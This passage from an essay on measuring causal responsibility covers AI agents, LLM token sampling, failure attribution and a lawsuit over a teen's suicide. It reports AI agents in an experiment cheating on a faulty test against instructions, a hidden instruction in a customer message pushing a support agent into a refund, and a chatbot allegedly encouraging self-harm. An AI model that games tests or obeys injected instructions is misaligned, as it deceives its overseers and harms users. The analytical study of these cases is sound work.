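The degree of responsibility depends heavily on how the analyst divides the world into variables. Chockler and Halpern show this with the 11–0 election. If the analyst uses one variable for the first voter and a single variable for how the other ten voted, changing the second variable is enough to make the first voter decisive, so that voter's degree rises from 1/6 to 1/2. The block of ten has a degree of 1, because changing it alone would reverse the result.

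Analysts will face this choice when several AI agents are copies of one model. For example, eleven agents, ten of them copies, might unanimously approve a fraudulent payment. If the copies share a flaw that makes them approve such payments, it seems more accurate to treat them as one variable. If they saw different documents and could easily have disagreed, treating them as ten variables seems better. The eleventh agent acts the same way in both cases, but its degree of responsibility is three times as high in the first.

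Chockler and Halpern propose weighting the variables to deal with this. An agent's degree of responsibility equals its own weight divided by the sum of its weight and the weights of the other variables that have to change. But the analyst still has to choose the weights. If the first voter has a weight of 1, the block of ten needs a weight of 5 to bring the first voter's degree back to 1/6. A weight of 10, which seems the natural choice for ten voters, gives 1/11.

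Weights can also represent unequal contributions, but only in some cases. Suppose the pricing job was nine times as large as the reporting job. If either job alone would have crashed the database, weights proportional to size give the agents degrees of responsibility of 9/10 and 1/10. If the crash required both jobs, each agent still has a degree of 1, because removing either job would have prevented the crash.

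Some choices of variables are bad. The simplest model of the rock throwing has three variables: whether Suzy throws, whether Billy throws, and whether the bottle shatters. Suzy and Billy have identical roles in it, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. But this model can't distinguish a case where Suzy's rock arrives first from one where both rocks arrive together. Adding variables for whether each rock hits the bottle fixes this, and Billy's degree falls to 0. Someone defending Billy can therefore criticise the simple model for leaving out the fact, which everybody accepts, that Suzy's rock arrived first. Similarly, if the log shows that the database crashed a second before the reporting job began, nobody should judge the reporting agent with a model that ignores the order of events.

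Even in the better model, Suzy's degree of responsibility can be 1 or 1/2. It is 1 if the analyst may consider a situation in which Billy throws and misses, and 1/2 if the analyst rules that situation out as unreasonable because Billy is so accurate. The 2015 version also gives 1/2, because the analyst has to change Suzy's throw and hold Billy's miss fixed.

Other disagreements about variables arise without anyone making a mistake. An engineer may say the design of the road caused a traffic accident, while a mechanic names the brakes, a sociologist the pub near the highway and a psychologist the driver's depression. Halpern considers all of these answers reasonable. Each expert treats some factors as background and explains the accident by the remaining factors. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, a background factor can't be a cause.

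### What counts as normal

Two people can also agree on every variable and rule and still name different causes. In an example from the philosopher Joshua Knobe and a colleague, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, and professors are supposed to buy their own, but in practice both groups take them. An assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down a message. Both pass the "but for" test, because she would have had a pen if either of them had not taken one, but most people say that Professor Smith caused the problem.

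Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock explain this by ranking possible situations by how normal they are. To show that either person was a cause, the analyst imagines that only the other took a pen. Under the rules, it is more normal for only the assistant to take one, so the professor is the "better" cause.

The ranking depends on what someone means by normal. Halpern lists how often something happens, how typical it is, whether it conforms to a norm, and moral obligations, and reports that people seem to consider all of them, but they can conflict. Suppose it took both jobs to crash the database, and company policy allows price updates at noon but sales reports only at night. The reporting agent is the better cause if we judge by the policy. But suppose the reporting agent had ignored the policy every day for a year without trouble, and the pricing agent had hardly ever run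 at noon before. Then the pricing agent is the better cause if normal means frequent.

Halpern treats the ranking as subjective and calls it "something that lawyers can argue over", which seems right for this case. The company could reasonably say that a year of breaking a rule doesn't excuse breaking it again, while the developer of the reporting agent could say that the company had tolerated the violations. They disagree about which standard the agents had to meet, and more data about the database wouldn't resolve that.

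### Moral responsibility and disputed definitions of cause

*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) defines an agent as responsible for an outcome if it had control over its action, the action caused the outcome, and the agent believed it could have avoided being responsible by acting differently. Philosophers disagree a great deal about what control requires. For current AI systems, Beckers treats any action that results from the program running correctly as under the system's control.

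Beckers rejects Halpern and Pearl's 2015 definition of cause, partly because of an example from Rosenberg and Glymour. A gang leader orders an obedient gang to join him in a murder, and they all shoot the victim at the same time. Any one shot would have been fatal. If the leader hadn't decided to kill, nobody would have fired, so his decision passes the "but for" test by itself. That makes any larger combination of events redundant, so the followers are not part of a cause and their degree of responsibility is 0. Under the older version of the definition, a follower has a degree of 1/2, because the analyst can suppose that the leader didn't shoot and the follower did. If an AI agent acts and also instructs other agents to act, the 2015 definition could likewise give those other agents a degree of 0.

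His own definition starts from the idea that a cause is a necessary part of a set of facts that together guarantee the outcome. Causation can pass along a chain of such steps, and the agent's alternative action must not lead to the same outcome by the same route. The followers count as causes under this definition. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) derives a new definition from the role that causal claims play in learning and communicating a model, instead of from intuitions about examples like the gang. The new definition also covers nondeterministic models, where an outcome can depend on an action even if a different action only might have changed it. It gives almost the same verdicts as his earlier definition, which is some evidence that he hasn't merely fitted it to his favourite cases. But researchers still don't agree on a definition.

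The belief condition has two parts. An agent should make a bad outcome as unlikely as possible and, among actions that do this equally well, should choose one least likely to cause it. The second part covers a member of a firing squad who is certain that the others will shoot. He can't make the prisoner's death any less likely, but he can avoid being one of its causes. If only the probability of death mattered and every member was certain that the others would shoot, nobody would be responsible.

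Beckers defines a degree of responsibility for agents that meet these conditions. It is the amount by which the agent thought its action raised the probability of the outcome, plus α times the amount by which it raised the probability of causing the outcome. Both increases are measured against the best alternative, and α sets how much causing the outcome matters.

Suppose the pricing agent runs at noon on 95% of days and the reporting agent on 10%, and each has accurate beliefs about the other. On the day of the crash, both run.

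| | Pricing agent | Reporting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Either job is enough | 0.90 + α | 0.05 + α |
| It takes both | 0.10 + 0.10α | 0.95 + 0.95α |

Under Beckers's definition, which agent is more responsible also depends on whether either job alone could crash the database or it took both. If either was enough, the reporting agent could expect a crash almost regardless of what it did, so the pricing agent is more responsible. If it took both, the reporting agent is more responsible, because it knew that the pricing job was almost certainly running and that its own would bring the database down. Chockler and Halpern's definition gives the two agents equal degrees of responsibility within each row.

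### When a person supervises the system

In many workplaces, software makes the easy decisions and passes the difficult ones to a person. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) classifies the errors of such a system by what a person making every decision alone would have done. An error is avoidable if that person would have got the case right, and inevitable if they would have made the same error.

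One test used software that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays and asks for help when it is unsure. The combined system made 158 errors, 73 avoidable and 85 inevitable. The software had asked for help with only 2 of the 85 inevitable errors.

Under a "but for" test, the software is responsible for failing to ask for help in the 73 avoidable cases, or 46% of the errors. Qi and colleagues also hold it responsible, together with whoever designed the rule for asking, for the 83 inevitable errors that it didn't flag. The total is then 156 errors, or 99%, which leaves the doctor with 2. They accept that asking would not have changed the diagnosis in those 83 cases, but they argue that a responsible AI system should always act as if a person might be able to help, so they judge it by the beliefs it should have had. This is a sensible standard for designing software, but it drops the requirement that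 the failure to ask made a difference. A hospital that used the 99% figure to decide who should pay for patients' injuries would hold the software's developer liable for many errors that the hospital's own doctors would have made.

The "doctor" in this test was a second, stronger neural network, so the researchers could run it on every X-ray and see what it would have decided. With a real doctor, they would need to know which errors the doctor shares with the software, as with the missed tumours.

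### Sharing out a fixed total

Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to a fixed total, so when two agents each have a degree of 1, the degrees don't show how to split a bill between them. Several researchers have divided responsibility using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. It gives each agent the average amount that it adds on joining a group, taken over every order in which the agents could join. Qi and colleagues object that this can assign more blame to agents simply for contributing more to a task.

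In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) apply the rule to two self-driving cars approaching a junction in snow. Braking has a 20% chance of failing to stop the first car and a 60% chance of failing to stop the second. The cars crash only if neither stops. Both choose not to brake, and they crash.

To calculate what each car adds, the analyst needs the probability of a crash when only some of the cars stick to their actual choices. Mu and Najib assume that the other cars do whatever makes a crash least likely.

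| Cars that stick to not braking | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 12% |
| First car only | 60% |
| Second car only | 20% |
| Both | 100% |

If the first car's actual behavior is added first, the probability of a crash rises from 0.12 to 0.60, an increase of 0.48. If it is added second, the probability rises from 0.20 to 1, an increase of 0.80. The first car's responsibility is the average of these increases, 0.64. The second car's, calculated the same way, is 0.24. The total is 0.88 rather than 1 because there was a 12% chance of a crash even if both cars did their best. The first car bears more responsibility because its braking would have reduced the risk more than the second car's. If both had braked and crashed anyway, neither would bear any responsibility.

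The assumption about the other car is a choice of baseline. If the analyst instead assumes that a car outside the group brakes only half the time, perhaps because that is typical in snow, the shares fall to 0.36 and 0.16, since much of the danger now counts as normal.

Adding a variable can also change the ranking. In this model, the second car's poor grip lowers its responsibility, because the car could do little to prevent the crash. But suppose its operator could have fitted winter tyres, which would have cut its chance of failing to stop to 20%. If the model includes that option, both cars have a responsibility of 0.48. The second car's operator will therefore want the model to treat the poor grip as a fixed condition, like the weather, while the first car's operator will want it to include the tyres.

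### Apportioning two risk factors

In that example the cars' chances of stopping are known, but in medicine and law people often know only how common an injury is under each combination of causes. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses lung cancer rates among workers. The rate was 0.12% among those who neither smoked nor worked with asbestos, 0.95% among those who only smoked, 0.67% among those exposed only to asbestos, and 4.51% among those with both exposures. If a worker with both exposures has lung cancer, how much of the responsibility belongs to smoking and how much to asbestos?

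Luo and colleagues assume that there is no confounding, that neither exposure affects the other, and that neither ever prevents cancer. A worker with both exposures and cancer must then belong to one of five causal types. Their simplest rule divides responsibility equally between the exposures that play an active part.

| Causal type | Smoking's share | Asbestos's share |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer only with both exposures | 50% | 50% |
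| Cancer with either exposure | 50% | 50% |
| Cancer if and only if the person smokes | 100% | 0% |
| Cancer if and only if exposed to asbestos | 0% | 100% |
| Cancer in any case | 0% | 0% |

Nobody can tell which type a particular worker belongs to, and the rates don't determine how common most of the types are. For example, the type that needs both exposures could make up between 67% and 79% of such workers. But the rates do determine the average shares exactly, at 51.8% for smoking and 45.6% for asbestos. The other 2.7% goes to whatever would have caused the cancer anyway.

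The uncertainty disappears because swapping types in a way that preserves the cancer rates also preserves smoking's total share. Suppose one person gets cancer only from smoking and another gets it only from asbestos. If we replace them with one person who needs both exposures and one for whom either is enough, all four cancer rates stay the same, much as the rates did when a swap of outcomes turned model A into model B in Maria's case. Smoking's total share is 100% + 0% before the replacement and 50% + 50% after it.

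Other rules don't always balance this way, and when they don't, the data give a range. Luo and colleagues compare four rules on the same cancer rates.

| Rule | Smoking | Asbestos | Background factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split between active exposures | 51.8% | 45.6% | 2.7% |
| More responsibility for background factors | 32.6% | 30.1% | 37.4% |
| Harsher on smoking | 61.2–62.4% | 35.2–36.5% | 2.4% |
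| Harsher on the workplace | 40.2–41.4% | 56.2–57.4% | 2.4% |

The ranges are only about one percentage point wide, so nearly all of the disagreement comes from the rule. Someone who considers negligent employers more blameworthy than smokers will find asbestos mainly responsible, and someone with the opposite view will find smoking mainly responsible. Luo and colleagues leave the choice of rule to experts in the relevant field.

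Under the same assumptions, Chockler and Halpern's measure puts smoking's expected degree of responsibility between 85% and 91%, and asbestos's between 79% and 85%. Both are high because removing either exposure alone would have prevented cancer in most of these workers. These figures would suit a court that wants to know whether the employer made a difference, but the equal split would be more suitable for dividing the damages.

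Courts don't always divide responsibility. In *Sienkiewicz v. Greif*, which Luo and colleagues discuss, a person developed mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, after exposure both at work and from the general environment. The exposure at work had raised the risk by only about 18%. Assuming that this exposure never prevented the disease, the person would have had about a 15% chance of staying healthy without the exposure. The UK Supreme Court still assigned full responsibility to the exposure at work, because that exposure had materially increased the risk.

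The assumptions also need checking before anyone applies the method to AI. The cancer rates rise with each exposure, and Luo and colleagues take this as support for assuming that neither exposure prevents cancer. But as in Sam's case, the rates alone can't establish that. The method also doesn't allow for agents that affect each other, as two AI agents that read each other's messages often will.

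The choice of rule matters less with other data. Luo and colleagues repeated the calculation with an invented rate of 4.00% for workers exposed only to asbestos, leaving the other three rates unchanged. Even the rule that assigns more responsibility to smoking then gives it at most 33.5%, and asbestos has the largest share under all four rules.

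## Explaining what a language model or AI agent would have done

Engineers can often rerun an AI system with one thing changed, whereas nobody can rerun a worker's life without the asbestos. With the code, the model's parameters and a complete log, they can check much of what an analyst would otherwise have to assume. But language models generate text partly at random, and the code doesn't determine how to treat that randomness in the imagined alternative.

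### How a language model chooses a token

A language model writes one token at a time, each a word, part of a word or a symbol. At each step, a neural network takes the prompt and the reply so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A separate program, the sampler, then picks a token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the reply. This repeats until the sampler picks a token that ends the reply.

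Anyone who has the network can calculate its token probabilities for a different prompt, so only the sampler's choice is uncertain. If the operator has set the sampler to always take the most likely token, most of that uncertainty disappears too, although small numerical differences between runs can remain.

Suppose the benefits agency asks a language model whether to review Maria's claim, and the model can only answer A (review) or B (no review). Given her file, the model has a 0.6 probability of answering A, and it answers A. If the agency had removed her postcode from the file, that probability would have been 0.5. Would the model still have answered A?

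### Three ways to treat the randomness

One approach is to keep the random numbers that the sampler used. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, use a sampler that draws a separate random number, g, for each token from a lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution. It then picks the token with the highest value of

log p + g

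where p is the token's probability. Over many draws, this picks each token as often as its probability requires. To work out what the model would have written, the researchers recompute the probabilities for the changed text and reuse the old values of g.

In Maria's case, the sampler picks A if

g(B) − g(A) < log(p(A) / p(B))

The difference on the left is below log(0.6/0.4) in 60% of draws and below log(0.5/0.5) = 0 in 50%. Since the model answered A, the actual draw was one of the 60%. The chance that the same draw would also have produced A without the postcode is 0.5/0.6, or 5/6.

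If nobody saved the values of g, an analyst can reconstruct plausible ones. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) draws them at random from the values that would have produced the observed text, then uses them to generate the alternative text.

Another approach is to follow the model's actual sampler, which may work differently. Like the agency's flagging software, a common kind of sampler uses a single number between 0 and 1. In Maria's case, it picks A if the number is below 0.6. The number usually comes from a deterministic procedure called a pseudo-random generator, so we can settle the answer from a log. Without the postcode, the model would have answered A if the number was 0.3 and B if it was 0.55.

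Restarting the generator from the same seed, or initial value, may not reproduce the number used for the token in question, because the sequence starts over and that number may have come from the middle of it. Chatzi and colleagues therefore save the generator's state at every token.

The remaining approach treats the sampler's choice as ideal chance. In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers applies his chancy models, which draw an outcome again whenever one of its causes changes. The prompt is a cause of every token in the reply, so changing the prompt means drawing the whole reply again. Without the postcode, the chance of A is 1/2. An auditor can estimate this chance by running the model many times on the new prompt, without access to its code.

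With only two possible answers, the Gumbel sampler and the single-number sampler both give 5/6 if nobody knows the random numbers. They can disagree when there are three possible answers. Suppose a model answers X, Y or Z with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and it answered Y. A different prompt would change the probabilities to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

If the single-number sampler lists the answers in the order X, Y, Z, it picked Y because the random number was between 0.4 and 0.6. With the new prompt, Y covers the range from 0.2 to 0.5, so the model would have kept Y only if the number was below 0.5. If the sampler lists them in the order Y, X, Z, the number was below 0.2, and the model would certainly have kept Y.

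| Treatment of the randomness | Chance of keeping A (two answers) | Chance of keeping Y (three answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel noise held fixed | 5/6 | 100% |
| Single-number sampler, number unknown | 5/6 | 50% or 100%, depending on the order |
| Single-number sampler, number logged | 0% or 100% | 0% or 100% |
| Ideal chance | 1/2 | 30% |

Choosing between these treatments means choosing a coupling. Among couplings that fit the model's probabilities in Maria's case, the chance that the model would have kept its token ranges from 1/6 to 5/6, and fixed Gumbel noise gives the highest value. The two treatments differ by a larger factor in longer replies. If each of ten successive choices between two tokens had the same probabilities as Maria's, the model would have kept all ten tokens about 16% of the time with fixed Gumbel noise, but only 0.1% of the time under ideal chance.

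Beckers argues against using the actual random number generator. If the generator takes its seed from the time at which the model runs, the reply the model would have given to another prompt could be entirely different on Tuesday than on Wednesday, although the day has nothing to do with the question. The order of the vocabulary is just as irrelevant to the question.

The agency can describe how the model treats postcodes in general by reporting that including the postcode raised Maria's chance of a review from 50% to 60%, which is true under all three approaches. The logged number still matters for a complaint about one decision, as it did with the flagging software.

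### Counterfactual stability

Chatzi and colleagues chose Gumbel noise because it guarantees a property called counterfactual stability. Suppose the model picked token y. Under this property, it could have picked a different token, y′, only if

P(y′ | new prompt) / P(y′ | old prompt) > P(y | new prompt) / P(y | old prompt)

In other words, the change of prompt must have multiplied the probability of y′ by a larger factor than that of y. In one of their examples, A has a probability of 0.6 and the model picks it. If a change raises that probability to 0.7, the model must still pick A, whereas under ideal chance it would pick B 30% of the time. The guarantee can fail for samplers that exclude unlikely tokens, as many do in practice.

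Removing Maria's postcode lowers the probability of A and raises that of B, so stability allows a switch to B but doesn't determine how likely it is. The figure of 5/6 therefore also depends on the Gumbel method.

This extra assumption is easier to see in an example Beckers discusses. A model gives three answers probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, and picks the second. With another prompt, the second answer would be impossible, and the other two would have probabilities of 40% and 60%. Either of these answers is compatible with stability, but keeping the Gumbel noise fixed changes their probabilities to 35% and 65%, a shift that nothing in the model's actual answer justifies.

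Ravfogel and colleagues defend Gumbel noise mainly by pointing out that researchers have long used similar models to study how people make decisions. This precedent can justify using Gumbel noise as a convention, but it is weak evidence about what a particular language model would have written.

Holding the noise fixed helps isolate the effect of a change. Ravfogel and colleagues edited a language model, GPT2-XL, so that it would place the Louvre in Rome, and checked whether the edit affected unrelated sentences. An unedited model would usually continue those sentences differently with fresh noise but would repeat itself exactly with the same noise, so any difference under fixed noise must come from the edit. The edited model's continuations differed from the originals by about 10–15%, measured by how much one would have to change to turn one text into the other. Fixed noise would also suit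 a writer who wants to change one word in a generated text and keep the rest as similar as possible.

But even a small change can have large effects. Chatzi and colleagues had a model write a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure island but ends up alone and full of regret. They then changed her name to Maeve and regenerated the rest with the same random noise. The new story began almost identically, but Maeve was reunited with her lost love.

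The researchers also used the method to look for bias. They had a model invent people, with details such as age, sex, job and income, and then changed each person's sex while keeping the noise fixed. Men and women had the same median income in the original data, but most of the men would have had the same or a lower income if they had been women, and most of the women would have had the same or a higher income if they had been men. If the noise were drawn again, as with ideal chance, the average change over many people would be the same, but some incomes would rise or fall merely because of the new draw. A claim about how many individuals the model would have treated worse therefore depends on the coupling.

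Stability gives strange results in some cases. If a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000 and every number is equally likely whatever the prompt, stability implies that the model would have picked the same number with any other prompt. Under ideal chance, the probability of picking the same number is 1 in 1,000, which seems much more natural for a lottery.

Beckers also considers stability unsuitable for counterfactual explanations, which look for a small change to the prompt that would have led to a very different answer. With fixed Gumbel noise, Maria would have had a 1/6 chance of avoiding the review if the postcode had been removed, compared with 1/2 under ideal chance. Maria's lawyer would prefer the second figure, but ideal chance would still give 40% if removing the postcode had no effect on the probabilities, so most of that 1/2 reflects luck rather than the postcode.

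### Reading a log or running the agent again

An AI agent makes many such choices in a row, using tools and reacting to the results. When a run fails, developers want to know which step caused the failure. A common method is to have a person or a language model read the log and name the step.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that a reader of a finished log can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanied it. For example, researchers who compiled a list of common agent failures found that verification failures "appear frequently even in successful runs". Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to restore the agent to an earlier point, change only the suspected cause and let the agent continue, or to use an estimate validated against such tests.

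Even experts often disagree when they read the same log. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs from three agent systems. For each run, experts named the responsible agent or component and the decisive step. Before they discussed the uncertain cases, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 for the agent or component and 0.64 for the step. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

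An automated method that could search the complete logs matched the experts' final answers 65.9% of the time for the agent and 30.3% for the step. When it could also rerun the system to test possible explanations, these figures rose slightly to 66.7% and 33.3%. The tests included language models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. But the benchmark measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong about what would have prevented a failure.

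The verdict also depends on how the decisive step is defined. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, misses it. TraceElephant assigns the failure to the checker, because the system could still have recovered until then. Who&When, an earlier benchmark, assigns it to the agent that invented the fact, because that was the earliest step whose correction would have changed the outcome. Running the system again could confirm that correcting either step would have prevented the failure, but it couldn't show which definition to use.

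### Causal Agent Replay

Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay* that the best methods identified the right step on Who&When only about 14% of the time. Shah's software of the same name treats an agent's run as a causal model and tests each step by changing it. It can make the agent choose its action again, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history the agent sees, or switch to another model from that step onwards. It keeps the earlier steps as they were, reruns the later ones many times, and measures how often the outcome is bad.

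Suppose a customer's message to a support agent contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation, but it would decide to refund in only 40% of runs. If the software reruns the agent from the decision onward, the share of runs that end in a refund falls from 100% to 40%. The share also falls to 40% if the rerun starts at the order lookup, because the agent then makes the decision again. If the agent repeats only the last two steps, the share stays at 100%.

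We therefore can't distinguish the lookup from the decision by the size of the effect. Shah instead chooses the latest step at which trying again still makes a clear difference, the "point of commitment", which here is the decision. In the case of the invented fact, the same rule would usually select the checker.

This method overcounts when two steps cause a failure together. In one of Shah's simulations, the outcome was bad only if both steps went wrong. The total effect he gives, 0.91, implies that each step went wrong 30% of the time. Repeating both steps would lower the chance of a bad outcome from 100% to 9%, and repeating only the second would lower it to 30%. These reductions add up to 161 percentage points, but the total effect is only 91. Shah therefore also uses the Shapley value, the rule for dividing up a total that Mu and Najib applied to the two cars in the snow. The simulation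 gave 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps, close to the correct value of 0.455 each.

Shah tested the method only on artificial models whose true causes he knew, and his demonstrations used simulated tools because a real refund can't be rerun. The software also makes new random choices in every run, so it estimates how the agent tends to behave from a given point, not what the agent would have done with its original random numbers. Shah leaves shared random numbers for later work because they are hard to match up once two runs have diverged.

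### Audita and contested logs

After an accident, the companies involved may dispute the log itself. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, describe an audit system that combines a protected record with replay:

1. Each agent signs its messages and lists the earlier messages it acted on. A sealed record makes it possible to detect later changes.
2. After an incident, the system discards commands that never took effect.
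3. It uses Halpern's 2015 definition to find causes among the remaining commands, and gives each agent a degree of responsibility.
4. It runs the incident again without each suspected cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of the outcome falls by a set amount.

If messages are missing, the system reports a range for each agent's responsibility. Its guarantees assume that engineers can rerun every component exactly, that agents influence one another only through recorded messages, and that nobody steals a signing key. Exact replay may be impossible for models that another company hosts, and repeated runs provide only statistical evidence. The assumption about messages could fail if two robots react to each other's movements. Engineers would also have to rerun a physical accident in a simulator, so the verdict depends on how well the simulator represents the real machines.

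A correct replay can also mislead. Suppose a malicious agent issues a dangerous command whenever it receives a routine message from a planner, and cites that message as its reason. The accident would not have happened without the message, so the replay correctly identifies the innocent planner as a cause. Du and Chen therefore separate involvement from culpability. Their system finds an agent culpable only if the agent also broke a duty that somebody registered in advance. Replays cannot determine what those duties should be.

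### Whether a replay matches the original run

All these methods assume that the restored system is in the same state the original was in. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a scripted agent and no language model, so that any differences had to come from the rest of the system. The agent's tools failed at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. The researchers saved its state at 24 points, restored copies and compared how they continued.

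| Comparison | States that differed, 5% tool failures | States that differed, 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| Five restored copies with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored copies with the live run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| The same, after also restoring the position of the random stream | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Final results of the task, in any comparison | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The tool failures were generated from a stream of pseudo-random numbers, and the saved state didn't include the live run's position in that stream. Every copy started from the same wrong position, so the copies matched each other exactly. An engineer who compared only the copies would have concluded that the replay was exact.

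The final results never differed because the scripted agent kept retrying until its tools worked. The inexact replay was therefore good enough here to tell whether the task would have succeeded, but it could have given the wrong reason for a particular call's failure. A real agent might give up or change its plan after a failed call, and the missing position could then affect the outcome. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure how often that happens.

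They also tried to reproduce replies from a hosted language model by sending identical requests with the same seed. None of the four comparable calls gave the same reply, whereas a server they controlled reproduced all 34 calls. The hosted sample is tiny, but it illustrates why outside auditors may have to rely on probabilities even with a full log of the text.

Whether a replay counts as faithful also depends on what the auditor compares. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed all 71 failed runs from an older collection of tests in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They required the printed output, the changes to the databases and the test results to match. With the declared settings, 42 replays matched on all three. When the researchers also reset the random-number generator before every interaction, 68 did. This difference of 26 replays fell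 to 4 when they ignored the printed output, and disappeared when they compared only the test results.

In one run, two replays passed every check and had identical databases, but their random-number generators were in different states. The researchers then requested a password reset code from both. Both printed the same response but stored different data. Once the researchers gave both generators the same state, the difference disappeared. Two replays can therefore both be accurate up to the point of failure and still lead to different conclusions about what would have happened next.

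Even with an exact replay, an engineer must choose what to change. Suppose an agent deletes a file by mistake and later fails. The engineer could remove the mistake from the history the agent sees but leave the file missing, or could restore the file as well. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that editing only the history tests the effect of what the agent reads, given the damage already done, and can create a situation that would never arise in practice. The difference can be large. In a study of coding agents that they cite, the agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from a clean copy of the code, but only 36.5% when they continued from the code that earlier work had left.

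### When the coupling matters little

Sometimes an experiment produces a large enough effect that neither replay nor a choice of coupling is necessary. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade agents to write code specially to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the problem.

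Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions, and 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat cheated too. Suppose one of these agents cheated. Would it have been honest if it had worked alone? If the two groups are otherwise comparable, the lower bound from the case of Sam, the warehouse worker, gives

(0.94 − 0.07) / 0.94 = 93%

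The upper bound is 99%, so the choice of coupling hardly matters.

However, the groups are not fully comparable. In the team experiment, the cheats came from live teammates, so Vaid did not assign which agents would see one. A problem that made cheating tempting could have led both an agent and its teammates to cheat. Teams also received an extra sentence saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. In a separate experiment, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when they received that sentence, without seeing a cheat.

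A later experiment allows a better comparison because Vaid varied only the number of accepted cheats planted in the record, from zero to three. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in the first two experiments, one accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating from 44% to 96%. The next table applies the same bounds to several of Vaid's comparisons.

| Model and comparison | Cheated after seeing an accepted cheat | Cheated in the alternative | Chance that an agent that cheated would otherwise have been honest |
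|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, working alone | 94% | 7% | 93–99% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no cheat in the record | 96% | 44% | 54–58% |
| GPT-4.1, no cheat in the record | 86% | 9% | 90–100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, no cheat in the record | 58% | 17% | 71–100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, acceptance later reversed | 96% | 68% | 29–33% |

When the alternative is a record with no cheat, all the ranges are above 50%. For GPT-5.6 Luna, ideal chance gives 56%, and assuming that seeing a cheat never makes an agent more honest gives 54%. But each group had only 78 agents, so allowing for chance variation, the true lower bound could be just over 40%. The verdict that the cheat probably made the difference is therefore less secure for this model than the narrow range suggests.

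The baseline affects the result much more than the coupling does. At least 93% of the agents that cheated would have been honest if they had been working alone, a comparison that removes both the teammate's cheat and the sentence about acceptance. If only the cheat were removed, at least 54% would have been honest. In the last row, the cheat stays in the record with a note that an audit reversed its acceptance and penalised the cheat's author. At most a third would have been honest if they had seen that note. Someone who wants to blame the teammate will therefore choose a different comparison from someone who wants to blame the company for not auditing its accepted work.

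The figures also apply only to the models Vaid tested. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

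## Who should choose the model

Vaid could report several comparisons side by side because no decision depended on choosing one. A court that awards damages usually has to choose one comparison, and each side will have a preference.

### Two accounts of one death

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. That August his parents sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They claim that ChatGPT validated, encouraged and assisted his plans, according to a press release, Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they also accuse ChatGPT of systematically isolating him from his loved ones.

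OpenAI replied in November that ChatGPT had not caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that Adam had described having recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. TechSpot quotes another part of the filing, which attributes the harm at least partly to his "misuse" of the product, since OpenAI's terms forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm.

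The last row of this table is an inference from each side's argument.

| | Adam's parents | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | The design of ChatGPT | Risk factors that came before ChatGPT |
| ChatGPT's influence | It encouraged him and cut him off from others | It repeatedly directed him to help |
| Who broke a rule | OpenAI, by releasing an unsafe product | Adam, by breaking the terms of use |
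| Implied alternative | With a safer design, he would have lived | Without ChatGPT, he might still have died |

Both sides could accept every message in the chat log and still disagree. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have died anyway, but they could also have made him more vulnerable to a harmful reply. The number of referrals doesn't settle the disagreement, because a chatbot can help a person in one conversation and harm him in another. Engineers could replay the conversations with a safer version of ChatGPT to see what it would have written, but they can't find out how Adam would have responded.

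The baseline is also open, since he might have had no chatbot, one that ended the conversation, or one that alerted his parents. California juries ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. It need not be the only cause, so the earlier risk factors don't defeat the claim by themselves. But conduct generally doesn't count as a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it, so the jury must still consider the counterfactual. According to Courthouse News, the complaint in a related case alleges that a man would not have killed his mother and himself "but for" his relationship with ChatGPT.

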